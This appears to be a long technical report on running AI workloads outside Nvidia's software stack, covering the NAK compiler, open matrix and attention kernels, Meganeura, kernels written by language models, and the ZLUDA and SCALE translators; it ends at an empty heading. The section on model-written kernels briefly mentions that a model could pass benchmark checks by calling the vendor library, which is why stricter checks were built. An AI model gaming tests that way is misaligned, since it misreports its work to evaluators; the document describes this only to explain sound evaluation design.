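Tools that only read SASS have kept up with new GPU generations better than assemblers have. PNF Software's *Reversing Nvidia GPU’s SASS code* presents a commercial disassembler, with an experimental decompiler, for every generation from Volta to Blackwell. Reading SASS is easier than writing it, since a disassembler is useful even if its developers have misunderstood a timing field.

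### NAK, the compiler in regular use

Faith Ekstrand of the software consultancy Collabora leads development of the NVK driver and started NAK (Nvidia Awesome Kompiler) as its compiler. In *nouveau,nvk*, Ekstrand first proposed adding NAK to Mesa after about six months of work. At that point it handled compute programs on Turing and little else. The code that fills in the barriers and stall counts was wrong for reasons Ekstrand could not yet explain, so programs had to run one instruction at a time to give correct results. The register allocator was solid and worked even when Ekstrand limited it to 18 registers. NAK also passed some tests that the older compiler failed.

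NAK became part of Mesa 24.0, and Phoronix's *Rust-Written NAK Compiler Merged For Nouveau/NVK In Mesa 24.0* reported that it was the default for Turing and newer GPUs. Its input is NIR, which Mesa's *NIR Intermediate Representation (NIR)* describes as the optimizing compiler stack at the core of most Mesa drivers. In *Writing compilers in Rust?* (2023), Ekstrand explains that NIR does as much of the general optimisation as possible and NAK turns the result into "a blob of bytes". NAK therefore does the job that ptxas does for CUDA.

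NAK's timing data comes from Nvidia. For years the developers relied on worst-case latencies that they had reverse-engineered. In *Nouveau/NVK Update* (2025), Ekstrand reported real latencies for Turing and later generations, which Nvidia had supplied and Dave Airlie had added to the compiler. Another contributor then wrote a scheduler that reorders instructions after register allocation. By the compiler's own estimate, it cut the cycle count by 14% compared with NAK's earlier output. Mesa tells contributors that Red Hat holds the documents behind the latencies under a non-disclosure agreement and that anyone who needs a missing figure should ask one of two developers. Keeping NAK fast on new chips therefore depends partly on Nvidia's cooperation, even though the compiler's source code is open.

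NAK also supports tensor cores, which Vulkan programs use through the cooperative matrix extension. In August 2025, Mesa 25.2.0 added this extension to NVK for Turing and newer GPUs (Mesa, 2025). *Cooperative Matrix in NVK* (Herbst, 2025) lists support for 8-bit integers and 16- and 32-bit floating-point numbers, in all the block sizes the hardware allows. It does not list bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training.

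Herbst's first version ran a matrix benchmark at 20% of the speed of Nvidia's driver. The main version of Mesa later reached up to 70%, and a development branch up to 92%. Most of the gain came from fixing two mistakes:

- **Shared memory settings.** NVK reserved shared memory in a way that let only one of two possible groups of threads run at once. Correcting this doubled the speed.
- **Memory barriers.** The compiled code waited for memory operations to become visible to the whole GPU when visibility within one group of threads was enough. The narrower instruction added 50%.

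Better address calculation added another 5%. Load and store instructions on Nvidia GPUs can add up several address components themselves, but NIR did not use this. Ekstrand (2026) returned to the subject this May in *Optimizing memory access in NIR*.

These results are the best measured evidence on NAK's speed, but the benchmark is tiny, and Ekstrand describes such tests as really measuring memory access. The results compare NAK with Nvidia's Vulkan driver, which has its own route to SASS, so they do not show how NAK compares with ptxas on the same compute kernel. No such measurement seems to exist. The developers already had working tensor-core instructions when the benchmark ran at 20%, which suggests that knowing the instruction encoding was not the main obstacle to speed.

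### tinygrad's route through NIR

tinygrad usually still needs Nvidia's compiler on Nvidia GPUs, but version 0.12 added an alternative. The framework can now express its kernels in NIR, and NAK turns them into SASS, so no PTX or ptxas is involved. Ferramentas Linux's *Tinygrad Integrates Mesa NIR, Unlocking Open-Source AI for NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), a blog post, dates the addition to October 2025, before the 0.12 release.

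Phoronix's *Tinygrad 0.12 Released With Mesa NIR/NAK Support* concluded that a fully free software stack on Nvidia hardware was now possible. That is true of the CPU-side software and the GPU kernels if the user also chooses an open kernel driver, but the GPU still runs Nvidia's closed firmware. Tinygrad's NIR back end can also target LLVMpipe, Mesa's CPU-based software renderer, so developers can test kernels without a GPU.

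It's less clear how useful the route is for large models. Phoronix's report gives no speeds and does not mention tensor cores. NAK can encode tensor-core instructions, but this helps tinygrad only if tinygrad emits the corresponding matrix operations in NIR. Otherwise, matrix multiplication runs on ordinary arithmetic units, which are several times slower on recent GPUs. Hardware support limits the route further, since tinygrad lists only Ampere and Ada GPUs for its own Nvidia runtime, while NAK also handles older generations and Blackwell.

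### What a new GPU generation requires

Nvidia's command format changes slowly, but its instruction encoding does not stay fixed, so Ekstrand began with Turing alone. For each generation, NAK's developers have to check the encodings and opcodes, find out which kinds of operand each instruction accepts, obtain new latencies and run the tests on real hardware. Supporting old generations can be just as difficult. Kepler has two instruction sets, one close to Fermi's, and contributors had to implement both.

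According to Ekstrand's 2025 talk, Blackwell brought the largest change to the instruction set since Turing. Arithmetic instructions can no longer read directly from constant memory, where a kernel's arguments are usually stored, so the compiler has to load those values into registers first. Many more instructions accept uniform registers, which hold one value for a whole warp. Nvidia also rearranged the descriptor used to launch a compute job, so the driver needed changes as well as the compiler.

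Much of the delay came from a shortage of graphics cards at first and Nvidia's late publication of the necessary header files. Airlie got a card in March 2025 and Ekstrand in May, while Mel never got one and worked from the disassembler's output. The remaining work went quickly once the kernel driver was stable. In *nvk* (2025), Airlie describes about a month of work to enable Blackwell. NVK passed Vulkan's conformance tests on 1 August, roughly six months after the first Blackwell graphics cards went on sale. Mesa warns that support for a new generation may take up to a year.

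A restriction inside ptxas would therefore be hard to avoid on a new chip only until NAK supports that chip. Nvidia can lengthen the wait without changing ptxas, by publishing headers later or withholding latency figures. Without the latency figures, NAK's developers could go back to worst-case guesses and produce slower code that still works.

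## Whether open code matches vendor libraries in matrix multiplication and attention

NAK can emit tensor-core instructions, but a model's speed depends on the GPU kernels that use them. Matrix multiplication and attention account for nearly all of the arithmetic in current AI models, so an independent stack that runs these two operations slowly will run the models slowly, however well its driver and assembler work.

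Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer multiplies its data by several large matrices of learned weights. It also applies attention, which lets each token (a word or part of a word) draw on information from other tokens. Attention also consists mostly of matrix products. The other steps do far less arithmetic. For example, adding two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 17 million operations, while multiplying them takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, which is 8,192 times as many.

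### What a tuned matrix multiplication does

An RTX 4090 can perform at most about 165 trillion of these operations per second (165 teraflops) with 16-bit inputs. At that speed, the standard method needs at least 0.83 milliseconds to compute the 4,096 by 4,096 product. A kernel that reaches 90% of the peak takes 0.93 ms, and one that reaches 60% takes 1.39 ms, which is 50% longer.

The main obstacle to reaching 90% is memory. Each multiplication needs two inputs of two bytes each. If the kernel fetched them from the GPU's main memory every time, it would move 275 gigabytes. At one terabyte per second, that would take 0.27 seconds, about 330 times as long as the arithmetic.

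Kernels avoid this by tiling. A block of threads might compute a 128 by 128 tile of the output, loading the rows and columns it needs into shared memory piece by piece and using each number 128 times. As Yang, Deng and colleagues explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), a read from main memory takes roughly twenty times as long as one from shared memory. Tiling cuts the traffic in the example to about 2.1 gigabytes, but moving that data still takes 2.1 ms, longer than the arithmetic. So a good kernel also runs blocks at about the same time if they need the same rows or columns, which lets the GPU's larger shared cache supply the repeated reads.

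The tensor cores must also stay busy while data is loading. In a pipelined loop, the kernel requests the next tiles while the tensor cores work on earlier ones. Keeping more tiles in flight reduces idle time, but each needs its own space in shared memory. Some kernels also use separate warps for copying data and for computing.

The right matrix instruction depends on the chip and the data type. Nvidia's older instruction, `mma.sync`, runs in a single warp. Hopper added `wgmma`, which a group of warps issues together. Blackwell added `tcgen05.mma`, which a single thread issues and which keeps its running totals in a separate tensor memory. On a Blackwell GB300, Yang and colleagues found that `mma.sync` and `tcgen05.mma` gave identical results for 16-bit inputs but not for 8-bit ones.

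A kernel that uses the GPU's tensor cores can still be much slower than cuBLAS. *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) measured cuBLAS at 96.5% of the GPU's theoretical peak on matrices of 32,768 by 32,768, and a kernel written with CUDA's tensor-core interface at 54%. The paper attributes most of the difference to cuBLAS's use of shared memory, data padding and carefully chosen tile and block sizes.

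### FlashAttention

In attention, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are short rows of numbers. The kernel multiplies queries by keys to get a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each query's scores into weights that add up to one, which the kernel uses to average the values. A sequence of 8,192 tokens has about 67 million pairs, and a model repeats the calculation in dozens of parallel "heads". Writing these scores to main memory and reading them back would take most of the running time.

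FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published with open code in 2022, computes the scores in tiles and never stores the full table. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over all of a query's scores, including those the kernel has not computed yet. The kernel therefore keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (`m`), the sum of the weights (`l`) and the weighted sum of the values (`O`). Yang and colleagues write the update for each new tile, with scores `s` and values `v`, in a form equivalent to this:

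```
m_new = max(m, largest s in the tile)
a     = 2^(m - m_new)
l     = a*l + sum of 2^(s - m_new)
O     = a*O + sum of 2^(s - m_new) * v
m     = m_new
```

Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from overflowing, and the factor `a` rescales the earlier totals whenever the maximum changes. Suppose the first tile holds one score of 1 with value 10, and the second holds one score of 3 with value 20. After the first tile, `l` is 1 and `O` is 10. In the second tile, `a` is 0.25, so `l` becomes 1.25 and `O` becomes 22.5. Dividing `O` by `l` gives 18, the same result as a softmax over both scores at once.

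FlashAttention is open code, and its algorithm was developed independently of Nvidia. Many people use it because PyTorch's built-in attention function includes it. However, its second version uses parts of CUTLASS, Nvidia's open collection of C++ templates for matrix kernels.

### Triton kernels against cuBLAS and AMD's libraries

Yang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Meta compared Triton kernels with cuBLAS on 390 matrix products taken from the layers of 16 open-weight models. They used 16-bit inputs on a GB300. On products of more than 5 billion operations, the kernels that PyTorch's compiler generates reached 61 to 88% of cuBLAS's speed, depending on the type of layer. On smaller products they reached 59 to 88%. The team's own kernels, tuned for the GB300, reached 69 to 91% on the large products.

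The results looked better when the compiler merged a matrix product with the operation that follows it. Over 96 cases, the merged kernels ran at 85 to 125% of the speed of a baseline that ran cuBLAS and then a separate kernel. Launching the two kernels took 82% of the baseline's time, so merging helped mainly by removing a launch. In the team's own merged version, the GPU work took 1.8 times as long as the baseline's, but the two operations still finished sooner. This result matters for short operations but is weak evidence about long ones, where a launch is a tiny part of the total time.

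*AutoKernel* (2026) puts Triton's usual speed at 80 to 95% of cuBLAS's. Yang and colleagues report a lower range, which deserves more weight because it comes from a large set of named shapes on a current GPU.

On AMD GPUs the gap is smaller. *tritonBLAS* (2025) describes a library that chooses tile sizes by formula, without timing candidates. On an MI300X, with matrix sizes from Llama 3 models, the library outperformed PyTorch's standard matrix multiplication, which uses AMD's libraries, in 10 cases, by at most 10%.

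Triton's programming model also doesn't seem to limit performance severely. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports matrix kernels that exceed 80% of the hardware's limit and match expert-written code on Meta's own accelerator, which is not a GPU. Meta designs that chip, though, so its engineers had knowledge that outsiders writing for Nvidia GPUs lack.

### Gluon kernels for attention on AMD GPUs

Gluon, a relative of Triton, keeps Triton's tile-based style but lets the programmer control memory layouts, pipelining and the choice of matrix instruction. PyTorch's *TokenSpeed-Kernel* compares Gluon kernels with Triton and with AITER, AMD's own collection of open AI kernels, on an MI355X. The test model was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI.

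For attention over whole prompts, with 16-bit numbers and sequences of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, Gluon was the fastest in 14 of 15 cases. It was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as AITER and 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as the Triton version. The model's mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, used 4-bit weights and 8-bit data. In these layers, Gluon was 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast as AITER on the smallest batches. On medium batches, AITER was faster, but Gluon reached at least 90% of its speed. Replacing the Triton kernels with Gluon ones made the whole model produce output 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast.

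These kernels are open, but AMD contributed engineering help and computing time, so they don't show what outsiders can do alone. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the same project calls kernels from Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.

Open code can still depend on the vendor. AMD publishes the source of rocBLAS, Composable Kernel and AITER, and Nvidia publishes CUTLASS. Anyone can inspect and change these libraries, but users still depend mainly on the vendors' engineers to support the next chip. Yang and colleagues' Triton kernels were written outside Nvidia but still go through Nvidia's assembler, ptxas.

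### Meganeura: whole models through Vulkan and Metal

Meganeura, written by one independent researcher, is the most vendor-independent code with a detailed public comparison. It trains and runs models using Vulkan on most systems and Metal, Apple's graphics interface, on Macs. It has about 34,500 lines of Rust and 6,100 lines of GPU code, and it needs neither CUDA nor ROCm. On the AMD machines, it ran on Mesa's Vulkan driver.

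Malyshau (2026) compared *Meganeura* with PyTorch on five small models and five devices. The table gives Meganeura's time divided by PyTorch's when both had to use full 32-bit arithmetic, so a ratio below 1 means Meganeura was faster. The first number in each cell is for running the model, and the second is for one training step without the final weight update.

| Model | RTX 5070 | RX 7900 XT | Radeon 780M | Apple M3 | Intel graphics |
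|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M (text) | 1.93 / 2.87 | 1.10 / 1.22 | 0.72 / 0.95 | 1.32 / 2.00 | 0.74 / 1.00 |
| SmolVLA (robot control) | 1.84 / 2.27 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.94 | 1.88 / 2.06 | 0.56 / 0.68 |
| Diffusion U-Net (images) | 0.82 / 1.78 | 0.98 / 0.89 | 2.07 / 1.62 | 0.93 / 1.20 | 0.48 / 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 (image recognition) | 0.90 / 2.24 | 1.85 / 2.41 | 1.84 / 1.60 | 1.45 / 2.34 | 0.52 / 0.79 |
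| Whisper-tiny encoder (speech) | 2.65 / 2.78 | 1.06 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 1.22 (invalid) | 1.52 / 2.84 | 0.61 / 1.39 |

PyTorch used its compiler on the Nvidia and AMD GPUs but not on the Mac. On the Intel machine, it could not use the GPU and ran on the CPU instead, so the Intel column shows only that Meganeura works on that machine.

Meganeura did best on very small inputs, such as a single token, where it was faster in 12 of the 20 cases with a GPU reference. It fixes its sequence of launches in advance, which probably helps when the arithmetic is short. It prepared each model in at most 2.4 seconds, while PyTorch's compiler took 6 to 96 seconds.

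Meganeura was slower than PyTorch in every training comparison on the RTX 5070, and the gap grew when both programs could use their faster number formats. For PyTorch, this was TF32, which lets Nvidia's tensor cores process 32-bit data at reduced precision. With TF32, PyTorch's time for running ResNet-50 fell from 8.06 to 2.64 ms, while Meganeura's stayed at 7.3 ms. With the faster formats allowed, Meganeura took 4.6 times as long as PyTorch to train ResNet-50 and 4.0 times as long to train SmolLM2. ResNet-50 relies on convolutions, for which PyTorch uses cuDNN on Nvidia GPUs, so its results also give a rough idea of cuDNN's lead over one independent implementation.

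On the AMD GPUs, the faster formats barely changed PyTorch's times but sped up several models in Meganeura. On the RX 7900 XT, Meganeura's time for Whisper fell from 1.06 to 0.76 times PyTorch's, although its time for SmolVLA rose from 0.67 to 0.84 times PyTorch's. With the faster formats, Meganeura ran four of the five models at least slightly faster than PyTorch, up from two with full 32-bit arithmetic, but took 1.80 times as long on ResNet-50. Meganeura may compare better on AMD partly because PyTorch performs worse there. With full 32-bit arithmetic, PyTorch took 6.65 ms for a one-token step of SmolLM2 on the RX 7900 XT and 3.21 ms on the RTX 5070.

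Malyshau profiled the cases where Meganeura was furthest behind. In the ResNet-50 training step, convolutions took 89% of the GPU time, mostly in the kernels for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. He concludes that untuned kernels are responsible for the slowdown, and says he has found no limit in Vulkan itself. The profile supports this for ResNet-50, but it isn't evidence that a tuned Vulkan kernel would match cuDNN. In the faster mode, Meganeura also did not use the matrix units for the main matrix multiplications in two models on Nvidia, and using them made SmolVLA slower on both AMD devices.

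To pass the correctness checks, Meganeura's outputs had to agree with PyTorch's to within 1% and the sizes of its gradients to within 5%. Of 50 combinations of model, device and number format, 48 passed. The other two were Whisper training on the Radeon 780M, where the gradients differed by 17.8%. Meganeura's gradients on that device matched those it produced on the other AMD card, while PyTorch's differed between the two, which suggests a fault in PyTorch's newer AMD support. Malyshau still counts both results as invalid because there is no third program to compare them against. An earlier version of Meganeura rounded some numbers in the backward pass to 16 bits, which made the total gradient wrong by about 22% even though the forward results looked fine.

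The models are small (the largest has 135 million parameters), and Meganeura does not support training across many machines. On Nvidia hardware, it used more memory than PyTorch when training four of the five models, although the two programs count memory differently.

### Automatic search

Tuning a kernel by hand for each matrix size and GPU is slow, so several projects automate the search. Triton's autotuner takes a list of configurations, which set values such as tile size and pipeline depth, then compiles and times each one and stores the fastest. A matrix kernel can have thousands of legal configurations, and the search has to be repeated for each new matrix size.

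tinygrad uses a method called beam search. It represents a kernel as nested loops and has a list of changes it can make to them, such as unrolling a loop, spreading it across threads or using the matrix units. It tries each change on the starting kernel, compiles the results and times them on the actual GPU. It then keeps the fastest few, tries further changes on those, and stops when nothing improves the time. The user sets how many candidates survive each round. Keeping more makes it less likely that the search discards a kernel whose first change slows it down but whose second makes it much faster. It also means more compiling and timing.

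Tinygrad's search needs no expert knowledge of a chip beyond the list of changes it can try, which suits a small team that supports many GPUs. It can't discover a technique that isn't on that list. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Malyshau tested tinygrad, so their results don't show how close its search comes to cuBLAS.

All the candidates in such a search compute the same formula, provided the changes are correct. Their results may still differ in the last digits, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Yang and colleagues wrote a checker that reads compiled kernels and groups those that must give bit-identical results. It made no false matches across 51,152 configurations, and Triton's autotuner can use it to search within one group.

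### Kernels written by language models

A language model can write an entirely new kernel, but the kernel may be wrong. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks. Its main measure is the share of generated kernels that are correct and faster than a baseline by a chosen factor. The tasks come in three levels: single operations such as matrix multiplication, several operations to merge into one kernel, and complete model architectures (*STARK*, 2025).

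The original correctness checks were loose. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the allowed numerical error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ and ran each kernel more times before and during timing. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) cites several other groups that found weaknesses in the tests.

In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used stricter checks to train and test models at Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker. Their system compiles each kernel, runs it on random inputs, and compares the output's shape, type and values with PyTorch's. It then looks for forbidden calls to PyTorch's operations, because a model could otherwise pass by calling the vendor's library instead of writing the matrix multiplication itself. Only kernels that pass are timed, and they count as faster only if they beat PyTorch by more than 10%.

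| Model | Tasks solved in 8 attempts | Correct attempts | Faster than PyTorch | Faster than compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the starting model | 67.2% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.2% | 77.3% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| MusaCoder-27B | 93.2% | 88.6% | 15.0% | 9.2% |

On complete architectures, the best model, MusaCoder-27B, solved 72% of the tasks, but only 3.0% of its kernels beat compiled PyTorch. The figures for the smaller MusaCoder-9B are unreliable because the paper gives the share that beat PyTorch as 12.6% in the text and 5.4% in the results table. Only the higher figure would put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.7.

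These numbers come from Moore Threads, which has an interest in showing that models can write GPU code without a large software ecosystem. Anthropic has released newer models since. *KernelBench-Verified* similarly found that the models it tested rarely beat automatic compilation where arithmetic is the bottleneck, as in large matrix products. They did better at merging operations to reduce memory traffic, where PyTorch without its compiler is easy to beat.

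### How lasting the vendors' lead is

Nvidia renews its lead with each GPU generation because outsiders start late, as NAK's developers did with Blackwell. cuBLAS also has to be fast for any matrix a user gives it, and that breadth is hard to copy. Yang and colleagues worked out the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers by feeding it rows of zeros that also contained two huge numbers that cancel and one tiny number. The tiny number was lost if cuBLAS added it to one of the huge ones before they cancelled, so moving the numbers along the row revealed where cuBLAS splits each sum. Their Triton kernels then matched cuBLAS bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 random shapes. The other 60 differed because of a bug in cuBLAS, which left out the last few terms. The matching kernels still ran at only 56 to 93% of cuBLAS's speed on large products.

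One argument against vendor libraries keeping their lead is that most users don't need their breadth. A company serving one transformer uses a handful of matrix shapes and one attention kernel, which it can tune for its own GPU. The Gluon results show how much a few specialised kernels can gain over general Triton ones, although AMD helped to write them. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library for its V4 models. cuBLAS chooses a method based on batch size, so one user's answer could change with the number of other requests. DeepSeek's library reportedly matches or beats the usual method of splitting long sums in most major cases.

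The second argument is stronger for transformers than for AI in general, as Meganeura's convolution results suggest. It is also stronger on AMD GPUs, where outsiders have open libraries to study and the vendor's software is easier to beat. On Nvidia GPUs, general-purpose open kernels are still noticeably slower than cuBLAS. If matrix products take 80% of a training step and the open versions run at 75% of cuBLAS's speed, the step takes about 27% longer. A hobbyist could accept that, but a company with 10,000 GPUs would need about 2,700 more to finish at the same time, so it has good reason to use cuBLAS or pay engineers to tune the few kernels that matter.

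## Running CUDA programs on other makers' GPUs

To run CUDA code on another maker's GPUs, developers usually rewrite it. AMD's tool HIPIFY converts much of a CUDA program to HIP, and people fix the rest by hand, which often leaves them with two versions to maintain. Language models now do some of this work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, Anthropic told investors that Claude Mythos wrote or ported almost all the kernels that one Anthropic model needed to process prompts on AMD's MI355X, in about three days instead of six to twelve months. This is Anthropic's own claim about software it controls.

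Two tools let developers run CUDA programs on AMD GPUs without rewriting them. ZLUDA, an open-source project by Andrzej Janik, runs compiled programs by replacing Nvidia's libraries and translating the PTX inside the program. SCALE, a compiler from the London company Spectral Compute, needs the CUDA source code, which it compiles directly for AMD GPUs.

### One launch through ZLUDA

ZLUDA's *Quick start* uses a program that adds 1 and 2 on the GPU. Nvidia's compiler, nvcc, puts two versions of the kernel into the program file: SASS for one GPU generation, and PTX. The PTX has seven instructions, which load the three arguments, convert an address, add, store the sum and return. On an AMD GPU, the launch goes like this:

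1. The user starts the program with a setting that makes Linux search ZLUDA's folder for libraries first. The program asks for libcuda and gets ZLUDA's replacement, which has the same function names.
2. The program hands over its GPU code. Only Nvidia GPUs can execute the SASS, so ZLUDA takes the PTX.
3. ZLUDA's own compiler turns the PTX into LLVM's intermediate form and calls comgr, AMD's library for compiling at run time, to produce machine code for the installed GPU. ZLUDA keeps the result in a cache for the next start.
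4. The program calls `cuLaunchKernel` with the kernel, a grid of one block, a block of one thread and the location of the arguments. ZLUDA makes the matching call to HIP, and AMD's runtime writes a launch packet into a command queue.
5. The program waits for the GPU and reads the number 3 from memory.

The developers recorded the calls for their guide on Nvidia's own driver, because ZLUDA could not yet run this program when they wrote it.

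ptxas plays no part in this, but the program must contain PTX. Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm*, which tested the 2024 version, listed programs without PTX among those that ZLUDA could not handle. A software company could therefore block ZLUDA by shipping only SASS, at the price of a program that doesn't run on later Nvidia generations either.

### One launch through SCALE

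SCALE does most of its work before the program starts. *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming* (Pavlidakis, Kitching and colleagues, 2025) describes its compiler, which accepts nvcc's command-line options, so a project's build scripts can call it in nvcc's place. The compiler translates the adding kernel's source code into LLVM's intermediate form, and LLVM's AMD back end turns that into machine code, so the finished program contains AMD instructions. When the program launches the kernel, the call goes to Spectral Compute's own version of the CUDA runtime, which reaches the GPU through HSA, the interface of AMD's lower-level runtime, without using HIP.

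Build scripts are also written for Nvidia's GPU names, such as `sm_86`, and many CUDA programs compare the numbers in these names to decide which features to use. An AMD name such as `gfx1030` would break the comparison. SCALE therefore provides a copy of its toolkit directory for each AMD GPU, in which `sm_86` refers to that GPU by default.

SCALE compiles from the full source and has no PTX to translate at start-up. But someone who bought a closed program doesn't have its source, so of the two, only ZLUDA can help.

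Both tools replace Nvidia's software and hardware with AMD's, so the program depends on AMD's driver and closed firmware, as any HIP program does. A limit built into Nvidia's own stack would not affect the program, but one in AMD's driver or firmware would.

ZLUDA also depends on AMD's libraries staying compatible. In ROCm 6.4, AMD renumbered the actions in its comgr library, so when ZLUDA requested compilation, comgr would run a different action, such as linking. The failures were silent, and on Windows the library still reported the old version number while using the new numbering (ZLUDA, 2025).

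### Behaviour that Nvidia has not documented

CUDA programs rely on functions that Nvidia doesn't publicly document, which ZLUDA's developers call the Dark API. A driver function, `cuGetExportTable`, returns tables of pointers to them. Even the program that adds 1 and 2 uses these functions, to look up storage that belongs to its session on the GPU, so ZLUDA has to supply tables that behave the same way. Pavlidakis and colleagues work for a competitor, but they are right that this is a weakness of tools like ZLUDA, since Nvidia can change the tables at any time. SCALE doesn't need the tables because it replaces the CUDA runtime that uses them.

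ZLUDA's developers make up for the missing documentation by recording what real programs do. Their tracing tool logs each call with its arguments and result, saves the PTX, and lists any instruction that ZLUDA's compiler doesn't recognise. The first machine-learning target was a test from llm.c, a small C and CUDA project that trains a GPT-2 language model. The test makes 8,186 CUDA calls but uses only 44 different functions. ZLUDA used to fail at the first call, but by July 2025 it had reached the 552nd, with 16 of the 44 functions implemented.

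SCALE's developers have a similar problem with the language itself. Nvidia has published no formal specification of CUDA C++, so in practice valid code is whatever nvcc accepts. SCALE builds on Clang, an open compiler with somewhat different rules. Spectral Compute's 2026 slides, *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms*, give the example of a data structure whose field has the default value 2. If a kernel places the structure in shared memory, nvcc compiles the code and silently drops the 2. SCALE has a mode that follows nvcc's rules so that existing projects compile without changes.

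### Exact arithmetic and the size of a warp

A translated program can run to the end and still compute the wrong numbers. Janik aims for every instruction to give the same bits as on an Nvidia GPU or, where that is impossible, to stay within the error of Nvidia's cards. The version AMD paid for was less strict and ignored some instruction modifiers. It mainly served 3D renderers, where an imperceptibly different shade of red in a pixel is acceptable, according to ZLUDA's restart announcement of October 2024.

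For the new version, ZLUDA's developers wrote tests that run an instruction with every modifier on every possible input. They first checked the tests against Nvidia's own CUDA. ZLUDA's first run exposed several compiler bugs, and after the fixes some of the trickiest instructions, including the one that converts between number formats, gave results that were exact to the bit. Other instructions had not yet gone through the tests. Spectral Compute contributed a large revision of the test code, so the two projects share at least this part.

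Even when ZLUDA reproduces each instruction exactly, a whole model may give different results, because ZLUDA sends matrix products to AMD's library, which may add the numbers in a different order from Nvidia's cuBLAS.

Differences in warp size cause another kind of error. An Nvidia warp always has 32 threads, while some AMD GPUs run groups of 64. CUDA programs often store one bit per thread in a 32-bit number, or move data between threads at fixed distances, and both can fail in a group of 64. ZLUDA avoids the problem by supporting only consumer GPUs from the Radeon RX 5000 series onward. Janik dropped AMD's server GPUs, which companies use to train and serve large models, because the groups of 64 had never worked as well. SCALE can split each group of 64 into two warps of 32, or use all 64 and warn the programmer about suspicious masks. It supports the MI300X, a data-centre GPU.

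### Inline PTX

CUDA programmers often write PTX instructions inside their C++ code for speed. HIP doesn't accept these instructions, so anyone porting such a program has to replace them by hand. ZLUDA handles them like the rest of the program, which it receives entirely as PTX. SCALE's compiler has to parse them and find equivalents.

Simple cases translate well. The PTX instruction `lop3` applies any logical function to three inputs. In one example from the slides, SCALE turns it into two AMD instructions, and an addition of two 128-bit numbers takes four instructions in both languages. Moving data quickly between the threads of a warp is harder. AMD's general instruction for this is slow because it goes through the shared-memory hardware, while a second mechanism adds almost no overhead but allows only certain fixed patterns. SCALE's compiler looks for patterns that fit the fast mechanism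 and sometimes chains several fast moves together.

Nvidia's tensor-core instructions don't map well onto AMD hardware. In Spectral Compute's slides, one `mma.sync`, which multiplies a 16 by 8 block by an 8 by 8 block, becomes eight AMD matrix instructions with data movement and number conversions between them. The slides present this as the direction of the work. Even a correct translation keeps the tile sizes and memory layout that someone tuned for an Nvidia chip.

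### Closed libraries

Neither tool can make much use of cuBLAS itself, because Nvidia doesn't publish the source code that SCALE would need to compile it, and chose its kernels to suit its own chips. Both tools send the calls to AMD's libraries instead. ZLUDA maps cuBLAS to rocBLAS, cuBLASLt to hipBLASLt, and cuDNN to MIOpen, AMD's library of neural-network operations. SCALE also uses rocBLAS, and Spectral Compute plans to write its own replacements.

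This helps the programs that matter most for AI, because their large matrix products run on kernels that AMD tuned for its own GPUs. The translator handles only the calls and the smaller kernels around those products. ZLUDA's instructions for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, tell users to compile it with cuBLAS turned on. According to the instructions, the program then runs at native speed, but it may run slower without cuBLAS.

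Gaps in AMD's software also limit the mapping. AMD's official developer toolkit for Windows does not include MIOpen, so cuDNN calls fail there unless users install an unstable nightly build.

### ZLUDA from 2020 to version 6

Janik began ZLUDA in 2020 for Intel GPUs, while he worked at Intel. Intel considered funding the project but declined. AMD hired him as a contractor in 2022 to make it work on ROCm and paid for two years of development without announcing it. When AMD ended the contract, a clause in it let Janik publish the code, which he did in February 2024. Phoronix tested that version and found that many CUDA programs, including closed-source renderers, ran on Radeon GPUs without changes.

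In August 2024 Janik took the code down at AMD's request. He wrote in a notice, reproduced in Wccftech's *ZLUDA, The Open-Source Library For Running NVIDIA CUDA On AMD GPUs*, that AMD had approved the release by email but its legal department now considered the email not binding. He then restarted from the code he had written before the AMD contract.

By October he had a new funder, whom he did not name. The new plan put machine learning first and abandoned ray tracing, which had needed a lot of code and broke all the time. In mid-2025 the project had two full-time developers. In its report for the fourth quarter of 2025, it announced full support for llama.cpp.

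PyTorch was harder. The developers had hoped for initial support in that quarter, but in the first half of 2026 they were still adding PTX instructions and fixing compiler bugs revealed by users' PyTorch traces. In ZLUDA (2026), his update of 29 June, Janik wrote that commercial funding had ended roughly three months earlier, the second developer had stepped back, and ZLUDA was again his weekend project. He released version 6 the same day. Its main additions are support for the 3D program Blender and an unfinished version of 32-bit PhysX, Nvidia's physics effects for older games, because he now works on what he finds "the most entertaining". Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* describes a threefold speedup in the 2010 game Mafia II.

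There is little evidence on whether ZLUDA can train a model. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Solo dev enables running CUDA on AMD hardware in Windows* reported on a developer who trained a reinforcement-learning network on a Radeon RX 9060 XT, using a preview of ZLUDA version 6 and AMD's standard libraries. The run processed a median of 13,278 steps per second. The network had 2.2 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many as the small text model in Malyshau's Meganeura tests. The developer later rewrote the training code without ZLUDA or LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library, and reported much higher throughput. Because the rewrite removed both, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding translation.

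### SCALE's benchmarks

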